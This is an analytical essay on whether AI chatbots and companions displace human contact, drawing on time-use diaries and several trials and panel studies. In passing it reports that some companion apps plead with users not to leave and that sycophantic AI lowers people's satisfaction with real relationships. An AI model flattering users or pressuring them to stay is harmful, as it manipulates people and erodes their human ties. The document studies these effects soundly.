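Researchers in the United States mostly rely on the American Time Use Survey to tell whether people across the country are seeing less of their friends. The Census Bureau has carried out the survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since January 2003. Experiments and accidents of geography can't reveal this national trend, though they can show what a technology does to the people who get it or give it up.

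### How an interviewer reconstructs a day

The Census Bureau draws the sample for the American Time Use Survey from households that have just finished a series of interviews about employment. It picks one person aged 15 or over from each household at random and assigns them a day of the week. The day after, an interviewer phones and goes through that day with them in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Respondents report what they did, for how long, where they were and who was with them, though interviewers skip the last two questions for sleep, washing and other private activities. If respondents were doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one. Coders then give each activity a six-digit code. About 6,100 people took part in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026).

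Rinderknecht, Negraia and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Growth of Solitary Leisure in the U.S., 1965–2018* (2023) that going through yesterday in order, as people do for a time diary, is easier than estimating a typical month. The method affects the answer. The General Social Survey asks Americans how often they spend an evening with friends, neighbours or relatives, and research cited in Enghin Atalay's *A twenty-first century of solitude?* (2024) found no trend in their replies. The possible answers run from "never" to "daily" in a few broad steps, so the survey could easily miss a gradual decline, and the diaries are probably the better guide.

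In these figures, "socialising" covers only talking face to face and hosting or attending social events. Coders file dinner with friends under eating, a film at home with a partner under television, and phone calls under a separate category. The official figure for socialising is therefore much smaller than the time people spend in company.

### More days without company

On an average day in 2025, Americans spent 35 minutes socialising, down from 41 in 2015. The share who did any socialising fell from 38% to 30%. Dividing the minutes by the share shows that those who socialised spent a little under two hours on it in both years, and slightly longer in 2025. The average therefore fell because fewer people socialised on a given day.

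Functional substitution would produce this pattern, because someone whose need for company is already met would skip the whole visit. But anything else that keeps people at home would produce it too, and the trend began before chatbots.

Games and leisure computing, a category that includes social media, rose from 25 minutes a day to 37 over the same decade. Television still took up 2.6 of the 5.2 hours of daily leisure. The survey covers different people each year, so we can't tell from these averages whether those who spent more time on computers were the ones who socialised less.

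Time spent socialising has fallen most among the young. Pandey reports in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* that it fell from about an hour a day to 35 minutes over 20 years for people aged 15 to 24, while the average for all ages fell from 45 minutes to 35. Young people used to socialise much more than the average person, but now socialise about as much.

### When the decline happened

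The table lists the available figures in order. Those for 2003, 2019, 2021 and 2023 are converted from weekly hours that Deseret News (2024) took from Bloomberg, so they could be off by about 2 minutes either way. The others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | Minutes a day spent socialising |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 47 |
| 2014 | 43 |
| 2015 | 41 |
| 2019 | 39 |
| 2021 | 34 |
| 2022 | 34 |
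| 2023 | 34 |
| 2024 | 35 |
| 2025 | 35 |

About 8 of the 12 minutes of socialising lost since 2003 were lost before the pandemic, and the rest by 2021. The pandemic seems to have sped up a change already under way. The sociologist Patrick Sharkey found the same pattern in time spent at home, which rose by an hour and 39 minutes a day between 2003 and 2022.

Socialising has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Chatbots therefore can't be responsible for the drop to 35 minutes. But the flat line is weak evidence that they do no harm, because too few people use them for company to move a national average. Suppose the 4% of adults who told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship each lost 10 minutes of socialising a day:

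0.04 × 10 = 0.4 minutes

The headline figures are in whole minutes, so a loss of this size might not appear in them. To lower the average by 2 minutes, these users would each have to lose 50 minutes of socialising a day, which is more than most people spend on it. Displacement could also be holding back a recovery in socialising after the pandemic, though remote working could do that too.

Older diaries cover the years before the internet. Rinderknecht and colleagues combined surveys of working-age adults and found that leisure spent alone rose from 58 minutes a day in 1965 to 100 in 2003 and 119 in 2018. More than two-thirds of the increase had happened by 2003, before social media. Most of the increase from 1965 to 2018 was in watching television alone, which rose from 24 to 72 minutes a day.

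Leisure time with other people fell unevenly, from 173 minutes a day in 1965 to 151 in 2018. It was 192 minutes in 1975, 152 in 1998 and 167 in 2003. The overall fall was 22 minutes, while leisure time alone grew by about an hour, so most of the added time alone must have replaced something other than shared leisure. This measure counts watching television with family as time with others, which may be why it fell less than the informal socialising that Putnam tracked.

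The averages also combine households with opposite trends. Between 1965 and 2018, shared leisure grew by 17 minutes a day among married people with children but fell by 44 minutes a day among unmarried people living alone, a group that is now much larger. Changes in who people live with account for about a quarter of the growth in solitary leisure.

### Did the decline start too early to blame social media?

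Jeffrey Hall thinks the timing of the decline supports his experiments, which found little sign that social media displaces friends. According to the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says*, he plotted face-to-face time in the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021. It fell at a similar rate in all three countries, starting well before social media existed. He suspects work and commuting are the cause, since people who work longer hours spend more of their leisure alone.

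An early start shows that social media didn't begin the decline, but social media could still have helped continue it. If television cut the time one generation spent with other people by ten minutes a day, and phones cut the next generation's by another ten, the graph would show a single steady fall, and nobody could tell from its shape that the cause had changed.

The American decline wasn't perfectly steady either. *National Trends for Social Connection*, from the US health department, uses an analysis by Viji Diane Kannan and Peter Veazie to chart time spent with friends in any activity. That time fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to about 52 in 2008, recovered slightly to 55 in 2013, then dropped to about 36 in 2019 and 20 in the first year of the pandemic. On these figures, nearly four-fifths of the loss before the pandemic came after 2013, when smartphones and social media were spreading.

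Part of the apparent decline between 2003 and 2008 may come from a change in the survey. Atalay notes that in 2006 interviewers stopped asking high school students whom they were with at school, so he leaves out everyone under 18. That age group made up about 5.5% of the sample. If they had been reporting an average of three hours a day with classmates, the change would have lowered the national average for time with other people by about 10 minutes a day. If the survey change does explain part of the early decline, the later decline would stand out more.

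An ageing population could also increase time alone, since older people spend more time by themselves. Peng and Bauldry (2025), in *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, tried to separate the effects of age, generation and historical period, which is hard because a person's age and the current year determine their year of birth. They therefore assumed that people are least alone at around 35, which earlier research supports. On their central estimate, time alone outside work still rose by 42 minutes a day for women and 25 for men between 2003 and 2022, and the rise probably accelerated in the mid-2010s. They also conclude that age and generation matter more than period, but this conclusion concerns differences between people, such as a 75-year-old and a 35-year-old, and doesn't explain away the increase over time.

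Hall's explanation fits some groups better than others. He points out that people who stopped commuting in the pandemic didn't use the time to see friends, but the pandemic was a poor test because people were avoiding each other for other reasons. His explanation is harder to apply to teenagers. *Less in-person social interaction with peers among U.S. adolescents* found that college-bound high school seniors in 2016 spent an hour less a day with others in person than those in the late 1980s, even though their paid work had also declined and their homework had hardly changed.

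In the same research, the teenagers who used social media most also saw more of their friends. Hall would expect this, since sociable people are sociable both online and in person. The decline appeared only between generations. Social media could still be responsible if it changes what a whole group does together. For example, a girl without a phone has nobody to meet if her friends are all at home on theirs. But a comparison between generations would also reflect everything else that changed between the 1980s and 2016. Given the dates, Hall's argument that social media was not the main cause of the long decline is still fairly strong, but we can infer little from them about how much social media added to the decline after 2013.

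### What the diaries miss

For studying AI use, the largest gap in the data comes from recording only one main activity at a time. Someone who chats to an AI companion while cooking is recorded only as cooking. Rinderknecht and colleagues cite British diaries from 2000 to 2015 that did include second activities, and nearly all the growth in digital device use was as a second activity. In the American data, solitary computer use other than gaming hardly changed between 1998 and 2018, though phones clearly changed daily life more than that suggests.

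Even when talking to a chatbot is the main activity, researchers can't identify it in the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) gives coders examples for each category. Joining a chat room counts as leisure computing, while texting a friend or talking by video counts as a phone call. Neither list of examples mentions chatbots. Coders would most likely put an evening of talking to Replika under leisure computing, along with Facebook and aimless browsing, but they might record it as a phone call if the user told the interviewer only that he had been on the phone to his girlfriend.

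Diary coders classify tasks by their purpose. They count making a shopping list with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as household planning, and listening to the news on it as radio. By the same logic, filling in a tax form with ChatGPT's help would count as household finances, just as it would if the person had worked alone. The diaries therefore can't show when a chatbot has replaced the small requests for help that keep weak ties going.

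"Television" now also includes YouTube and Netflix, so some of the socialising that traditional television seems to have displaced was lost to the internet instead.

Atalay explains that a person counts as alone if nobody else is in the room, even during a long call with a sister. The rise in time alone would matter less if much of it were spent on the phone or online with friends. He found that, excluding work, sleep and other private activities, the share of time people spent alone rose by about 6.3 percentage points between 2003 and 2022. As main activities, email, computer use and phone calls account for about 0.6 points of that rise, and games for about 1.5. Even if all the time spent on these activities was sociable, two-thirds of the increase would remain.

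Most of these figures leave out work, where people meet many of their weak ties. Atalay mentions in a footnote that the share of working time spent alone barely changed between 2010 and 2019, then rose 15 percentage points by 2022. Contact with colleagues therefore changed far more abruptly than anything in the leisure data.

The 2025 results also lack diaries for 30 September to 11 November, because a government shutdown stopped the interviews. Statisticians gave extra weight to diaries from the rest of the quarter, which includes Thanksgiving and Christmas. The effect is probably small. The missing six weeks are about 12% of the year, so if people socialised 5 minutes a day less in those weeks than in the rest of the quarter, the annual average would be 0.6 minutes a day too high.

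The falling response rate is a bigger worry. It dropped from 58% in 2003 to 32% in 2024, according to the Substack newsletter robertsdavidn. Weighting can correct for age or sex, but not for how sociable people are. The survey therefore exaggerates the decline in socialising if people with busy social lives have become harder to reach by phone, and understates it if isolated people have stopped answering.

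Finally, time diaries record how long people spend together, but not how close they feel. In extra questions from 2010 to 2013, people rated their happiness at 4.67 out of 6 during activities with others and 4.08 during activities alone. They even reported being happier doing chores with others than enjoying leisure alone at home. But people may look for company when they are already in a good mood, and Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?* notes that older Americans spend more time alone without necessarily being lonely.

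### What would reveal displacement by AI

Better data may be coming, because in July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed adding questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027. They would cover whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks. According to the official notice, quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), no federal survey currently links AI use to a detailed record of people's activities. The bureau still needed clearance from the government's budget office when FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) appeared.

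These questions will be much more useful for describing AI use than for explaining its effects. Each person fills in one diary, so researchers will be comparing users with non-users, who may already differ in other ways. A list of tasks could also miss people who talk to a chatbot for company and don't think of that as a task.

The survey would also include few people who use AI for companionship. Two years of interviews at the 2025 rate would reach about 12,200 people, and if 4% of them use AI this way, that is roughly 490. On any given day most of them won't socialise at all and a few will socialise for hours, so the margin of error on their average socialising time would be at least about 5 minutes either way. The survey might detect a loss of 10 minutes a day, the amount expected from 20 minutes of AI use at a diversion ratio of 0.5. It would almost certainly miss the 2-minute loss expected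 at a ratio of 0.1.

A more useful diary study would let people list a chatbot when asked "who were you with?" and record what else they were doing at the time. Researchers would track the same people from before they started using a companion until months afterwards, and measure their time with the AI from usage logs rather than memory. They could then see whether the evenings new users spend with the chatbot were previously spent watching television or with friends. They would also need diaries from some of those friends to measure how much company the friends lost.

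## What happens in experiments that add or remove AI?

Until national time-use diaries record chatbot use, the best evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly give people an AI or take one away. Most have given people a chatbot, for periods ranging from a single conversation to six weeks. They have usually measured loneliness, which is easier to ask about than whether people have stopped contacting friends or family.

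### Relief that doesn't build up

People tend to feel less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. The main evidence is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and three co-authors. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they ran five experiments with adults recruited online. Chatting with a caring AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, while YouTube, video games and social media did little. An ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. The difference seemed to come from whether people felt the AI had heard and understood them.

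*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a later review of the field, reports that over a week of daily use, people got the same relief each time, but it didn't accumulate from one session to the next.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether two weeks of such chats would make people less lonely in general. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the trial of 296 first-semester students. Each day, some texted another new student they didn't know, some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in both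 the chatbot and journal groups.

The two sets of results are compatible. De Freitas and his co-authors asked how lonely people felt around the time of a chat, and Li's students also reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. But on day 15 the students answered standard questions about things like lacking companionship. A student who had felt better every evening could still truthfully report lacking companionship.

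A human texting partner could become a friend on campus, and the students paired with a person were the most likely to keep in touch after the study. De Freitas points out that these pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both factors could have favoured the human partner. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people, so an AI companion might do more for isolated older adults.

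Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. If she is right, making companions warmer won't meet the need to give support, but developers could get around this by making a companion seem to need its user. De Freitas argues that some apps already do this with messages that plead with users not to leave, and that people may then give an AI the care they would otherwise have given each other.

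These trials didn't test whether companions keep people apart. Li's result suggests that people would lose out if companions did, since a student who messaged Sam instead of a classmate would have missed most of the benefit.

Some evidence suggests that companions can help. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without the app, and felt more connected to their university. But the comparison group was given no other activity, and in Li's trial, people who wrote just a sentence a day in a journal also became slightly less lonely. Some of the benefit may have come from having a daily routine.

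### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Both activities involved sitting alone and typing, so any difference between the groups should have come from the companionship.

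Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, in satisfaction with friendships and family, or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. But only 155 people finished, 78 in one group and 77 in the other, and a trial of that size can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial was less than a quarter of that, so Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed a similar effect. Their result does make a large effect in either direction within three weeks unlikely.

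Desire for company did change. After one and two weeks, it was about half a point higher on a five-point scale among Replika users than among the word-game players. This is weak evidence against functional substitution, which predicts the opposite. The difference had disappeared by day 21, and it was one of only two significant results among nearly twenty comparisons over time. The questions were also about wanting "company" or someone to talk to, without specifying a human, so ten minutes a day with Replika might have made people want more time with Replika.

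People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships. Their scores for social health, which covered friendships, family and belonging, showed no matching change. They may have noticed a benefit too small for the scale to detect, or they may have answered favourably because they liked the chatbot.

Four weeks later, 22% of those in the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. This suggests that Replika is not very habit-forming for the average person. It also means that most people in the trial were unlike the users who cause concern, who seek out a companion and stay with it for months.

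Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, who encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day while another 60 used technology as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot, but their reported liking for other people's company also grew. The researchers don't appear to have recorded whom participants met.

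### When everyone has a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, but one less suited to this question. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

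The differences between conditions were small. People who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely than people who typed, and those given personal topics ended it slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. These differences are hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people chatted each day, which the conditions affected. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average but typed for 4.4. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can reintroduce the kind of bias that random assignment is meant to remove.

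The most worrying finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their starting scores on the same measures. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He spends his evenings at home, feels lonely and talks to ChatGPT for half an hour instead of five minutes. He would look like someone the chatbot had isolated, and adjusting for his answers on the first day wouldn't correct this, because the breakup came later.

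The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can show which version of ChatGPT is better for people, but not whether any version is better than none. Across the whole sample, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the month. ChatGPT may have caused this, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have done so too. Comparing the nine conditions doesn't settle the question, because if every version had reduced its users' socialising by ten minutes a day, this would not have produced any difference between the groups.

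Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also gave everyone a chatbot, but they varied how hard it tried to form a relationship, the quality that matters most here. They made five versions of the same open model using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The coldest version was formal and distant, and the warmest joked, showed emotion and described experiences of its own. The team had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

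The warmer, relationship-seeking versions made people more attached. On 100-point scales, their users felt about 10 points more understood than users of the colder versions, 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. However, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment was highest for a moderately warm version, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level of warmth.

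None of this affected people's ties to each other. On a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness, people who used the warmer and colder versions differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the trial was large enough that a difference much above 0.1 is unlikely. This suggests that a month of brief, friendly chats does little to human relationships, and it is much stronger evidence than the Replika result. However, the trial compared one AI with another rather than comparing AI use with no AI use. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but they didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

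The growing demand for AI companionship is harder to dismiss. People might become attached to a chatbot well before they start seeing their friends less, in which case a four-week trial would measure the attachment but end before that happened. But they might also lose interest, as most of the Replika users did.

### Less satisfied with other people

As described earlier, an endlessly patient companion could raise people's expectations of each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. In its main trial, 1,364 Americans either had no AI or discussed personal dilemmas with an AI in twelve sessions over three weeks. Depending on the group, the AI agreed with participants, stayed neutral or challenged them.

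People who talked to the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one. The difference seemed to arise because users felt almost as understood by the agreeable AI as by the people in their lives. They felt more understood by people than by the chatbot by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points for users of the neutral AI. They didn't feel significantly less understood by people than users of the neutral AI did.

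Lower satisfaction didn't lead to less contact, at least within three weeks, as the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. So the trial supports the first half of the mechanism but not the second. Ibrahim and colleagues also report these effects relative to the neutral AI rather than the group with no AI, so the results show what flattery adds, not the overall effect of using a chatbot. The neutral AI was unusually reserved because the researchers removed affirming language from its replies in a second step, so an ordinary chatbot would probably fall between it and the flattering AI.

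A shorter experiment in the same paper provides some of the best evidence for functional substitution. The researchers asked 592 people to name a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about a personal problem, then had them discuss the problem with an agreeable or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the agreeable AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand it (by 0.18). Ibrahim and colleagues didn't check whether anyone then skipped talking to that person. Measures of time spent together could miss such a loss, because two friends might still have dinner every Thursday but stop discussing the problems that one of them now takes to a chatbot.

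### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already relied on it. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) quotes the study's lead author, Dora Zhao, as saying that earlier trials had studied people starting to use AI, whereas her team wanted to understand sustained use.

Between May and July 2026, researchers asked 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and a comparison group of 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. The one-day break made it harder for the comparison group to guess what the researchers were looking for. Participants answered up to five surveys and eleven short daily questionnaires, and many answered another survey two weeks after the trial.

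The table shows how the fourteen-day group changed relative to the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
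| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not (p = 0.053) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Emotional state and general well-being, which hadn't changed significantly during the break, showed no significant change two weeks later either.

The average difference in socialising time between the groups was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. The gap did widen significantly over the two weeks, but according to the abstract, giving up AI significantly increased socialising time itself. The evidence that people saw others more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that they spent longer with them.

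The gap widened gradually, which fits with people slowly getting back into the habit of asking each other for things. If AI reduced human contact only by taking up time, the gap should have opened almost at once, because people had that time back as soon as they stopped using it. Heavier daily users should also have benefited more, since they had more time to gain, but their loneliness didn't fall any more than lighter users' did. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had built more of their lives around it. However, people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

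About 42% of the comments from the fourteen-day group described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. In 19% of comments, people said they had sought more interaction, and in 9% they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. In 8%, they said they had turned to others for something they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. These comments, though few, are direct evidence that AI assistants take over the small requests described earlier.

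The trial doesn't support the idea that AI frees up time for friends. If it did, people who lost their assistant should have worked longer and seen less of others, but their reported working hours didn't change. Many people have fixed hours, though, so they may have got less done instead.

### How reliable is the result?

The effect on loneliness is small and the estimate is imprecise. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations and found one of 0.10. Based on the reported p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19. When a trial finds a significant effect much smaller than the one it was designed to detect, the estimate is more likely than usual to be too high. The researchers had also planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but changed the analysis to use every survey. The planned comparison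 gave a similar effect in the same direction.

As in Allcott's Facebook trial, participants knew what they had given up and reported their own social contact, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. But people also commonly expect a digital break to improve their mood and well-being, and participants didn't report either improvement. This makes expectations a less convincing explanation for the whole result.

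The groups were also offered different bonuses, $80 for completing the fourteen-day break and $5.71 for completing the one-day break. The larger bonus probably helped keep people in the trial, since 86% of the fourteen-day group answered the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, perhaps because they were busy with friends, their absence would make giving up AI look more beneficial than it was.

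We can estimate how different they would have to be. Had the one-day group stayed at the same rate as the other, about 13.5% of those remaining would have been people who in fact left. For their absence to create the whole effect:

0.10 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.74 standard deviations

For dropout alone to explain the result, loneliness would have to have fallen by 0.74 standard deviations more among the people who left than among those who stayed. That is a large difference, so dropout probably explains at most part of the result. Zhao and colleagues also gave more weight to remaining participants who resembled those who had left, and got similar estimates.

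Some participants used AI when they were supposed to avoid it, which would tend to hide an effect. In the fourteen-day group, 81% of those who answered the final survey had avoided AI throughout. The extension could also have missed someone using a different company's chatbot on their phone.

Two weeks after people could use AI again, loneliness was still lower in the fourteen-day group, and the difference was larger than before. This result is harder to explain. The group reported using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps people kept up the contacts they had revived. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though they hadn't at the end of the break, so some may just have been pleased to have managed without AI. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up survey.

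### Why removing AI may show more than adding it

Human contact barely changed in the trials that added a chatbot, but it did change in the one trial that removed AI. There are several reasons to expect this difference, though with only one removal trial, it could be due to chance.

One difference between the experiments is the amount of AI use involved. Fang and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day. At a diversion ratio of 0.1, they would lose about half a minute of company a day, and even at 0.5 they would lose less than 3 minutes. At the same ratios, ten minutes of Replika would displace between 1 and 5 minutes of company. A study of a few hundred people couldn't be expected to detect losses this small. Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up all their AI use at once, which came to at least 15 minutes a day.

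Timing also matters. In most of these trials, people talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, often about an assigned topic. A scheduled chat when nothing is wrong doesn't replace a call to a friend, so it leaves little room for functional substitution. Regular users have already learned when AI is useful to them, so taking it away means they can't use it at those times.

Habits also form slowly. A person who starts using a chatbot today still has colleagues who expect their questions and friends who expect their calls. Those questions and calls could take months to become less frequent, and no trial that added a chatbot has lasted that long. The larger effect among people with older accounts fits this explanation.

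But removing AI could also make it seem to have displaced more human contact than it did, because people may not go back to what they did before, as with social media. A woman who loses ChatGPT for two weeks might ask her mother for a recipe that she would once have looked up in a cookbook. Going without AI also gives people something new to talk about. A longer trial would help, because this extra contact should fade as people find other ways to get things done. The gap grew over the two weeks of Zhao and colleagues' trial, which is evidence against a brief novelty effect but doesn't show much about what would happen after two months.

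### What this means for companions

The best randomised evidence that AI reduces human contact concerns ordinary assistants rather than companions. A fifth of Zhao and colleagues' participants had never used AI socially. If the result is right, a rule covering only apps sold as companions would not address the loss of human contact caused by ordinary assistants.

The companion trials mostly enrolled people who hadn't chosen a companion and had them use one a little for a few weeks, so the results don't show that companions are safer. No trial covered here has taken companions away from people who already rely on them. Zhao and colleagues couldn't do this because they recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most attached to it.

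Such a trial might also produce confusing results. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology in the survey, though less than losing a pet. If researchers took Replika away for two weeks, its users might well become lonelier, as people do after a breakup. That would not show that Replika had been good for their friendships, because they might also be phoning their friends more.

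Researchers would therefore need to measure contact separately from loneliness, and keep measuring until the initial distress had passed. They could pay randomly chosen users to cut down gradually, which would be kinder than a sudden break, and count their calls and visits over several months. If contact rose and stayed higher after the distress had faded, the companion had probably been replacing people. If users remained just as isolated but became lonelier, it had probably been comforting them without keeping them from other people.

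## What happens over a year of use, and to whom?

Studies that follow existing users run many months longer than the trials did. But these people chose to use a chatbot, so selection bias is a problem again.

### Does chatbot use come before loneliness?

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 26% to 30% of participants in each survey had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. This is far more than the 4% in Pew's survey, partly because the study counted asking for advice on life decisions as social use. The average frequency of social use didn't change significantly over the year.

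A single survey could show only whether lonelier people use chatbots more. Repeated surveys let researchers ask which tends to change first. In its simplest form, the method uses two equations:

isolation now = a × isolation last time + b × chatbot use last time

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use last time + d × isolation last time

The terms with a and c account for how lonely people tend to stay lonely and chatbot users tend to keep using chatbots. If b is above zero, among people who were equally isolated last time, those who used chatbots more are now more isolated. If d is above zero, among people who used chatbots equally, those who were more isolated later used them more.

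Folk and Dunn asked people a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt. Those who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, and those who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more didn't go on to feel significantly less connected. Folk told 404 Media that the effects on isolation and on chatbot use were small and similar in size. He cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be driving both.

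In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbots are more likely to affect passing feelings of isolation. This is plausible, but the broader measure of social connection could still change. Hedrih reports that people tended to feel less connected four months after a breakup. If chatbot use had reduced connection as much as a breakup does, the study would probably have detected it.

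Chatbot use may not be the cause even when it comes first. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, and none predicted more chatbot use. That makes such events an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out slower changes such as a worsening illness.

Simple versions of the method can also make lasting differences between people look like effects. A shy man may always be somewhat lonelier and use chatbots somewhat more than average. One survey answer measures his loneliness imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference. Stricter models compare each person with their own usual level. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) did this with 753 Finnish adults surveyed six times. When their internet use became more problematic than usual, they also felt lonelier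 than usual, but neither change predicted the other six or twelve months later.

Folk and Dunn found that each change predicted the other four months later, but they describe their analysis as exploratory, and only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Folk thinks the results are consistent with people talking to AI in place of someone more rewarding. But people can feel more isolated without seeing anyone less, so the results don't show that AI replaced time with other people.

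### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* asked users how much time they spent with other people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and about a year later 439 of them answered a second survey.

About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the relationship at least partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to continue. They also later used them more for companionship and confided in them more, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done both at the start. Some people who start using chatbots for entertainment seem to develop a relationship with them.

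In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17). This means someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people, or at about the 43rd percentile if the scores follow a bell curve. The results were similar for companionship use (−0.14) and confiding in the chatbot (−0.15).

Either lost time or functional substitution would produce this pattern, but so would people turning to Character.AI because they already saw few others. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey and compared it with chatbot use in that same survey, so they couldn't check whether heavy users had always spent less time with others.

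Heavier use also went with lower well-being, and the researchers write that less time in person "mainly explained" this link. Their own figures suggest a smaller role. They estimate the part of the link that runs through time in person by multiplying two associations, the one between use and time in person and the one between time in person and well-being:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Time in person accounted for a little over a quarter of the link, and the remaining −0.06 had nothing to do with it. The researchers seem to have relied on this remainder no longer being statistically significant. But the evidence for the whole link was fairly weak to begin with (p = 0.025), so even a small reduction could make it non-significant. Among people still using chatbots, the remainder was larger and clearly significant, and time in person accounted for only about a sixth of the link.

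The timing also gives little support to a slow effect. After accounting for current use, the researchers found no significant direct link between how intensively people had used Character.AI a year earlier and their well-being. They also simulated people's use between the two surveys. The earlier the simulated use, the weaker its link with well-being at the second survey. That could happen if heavy use does harm quickly, or if people use chatbots more when they are already having a bad month.

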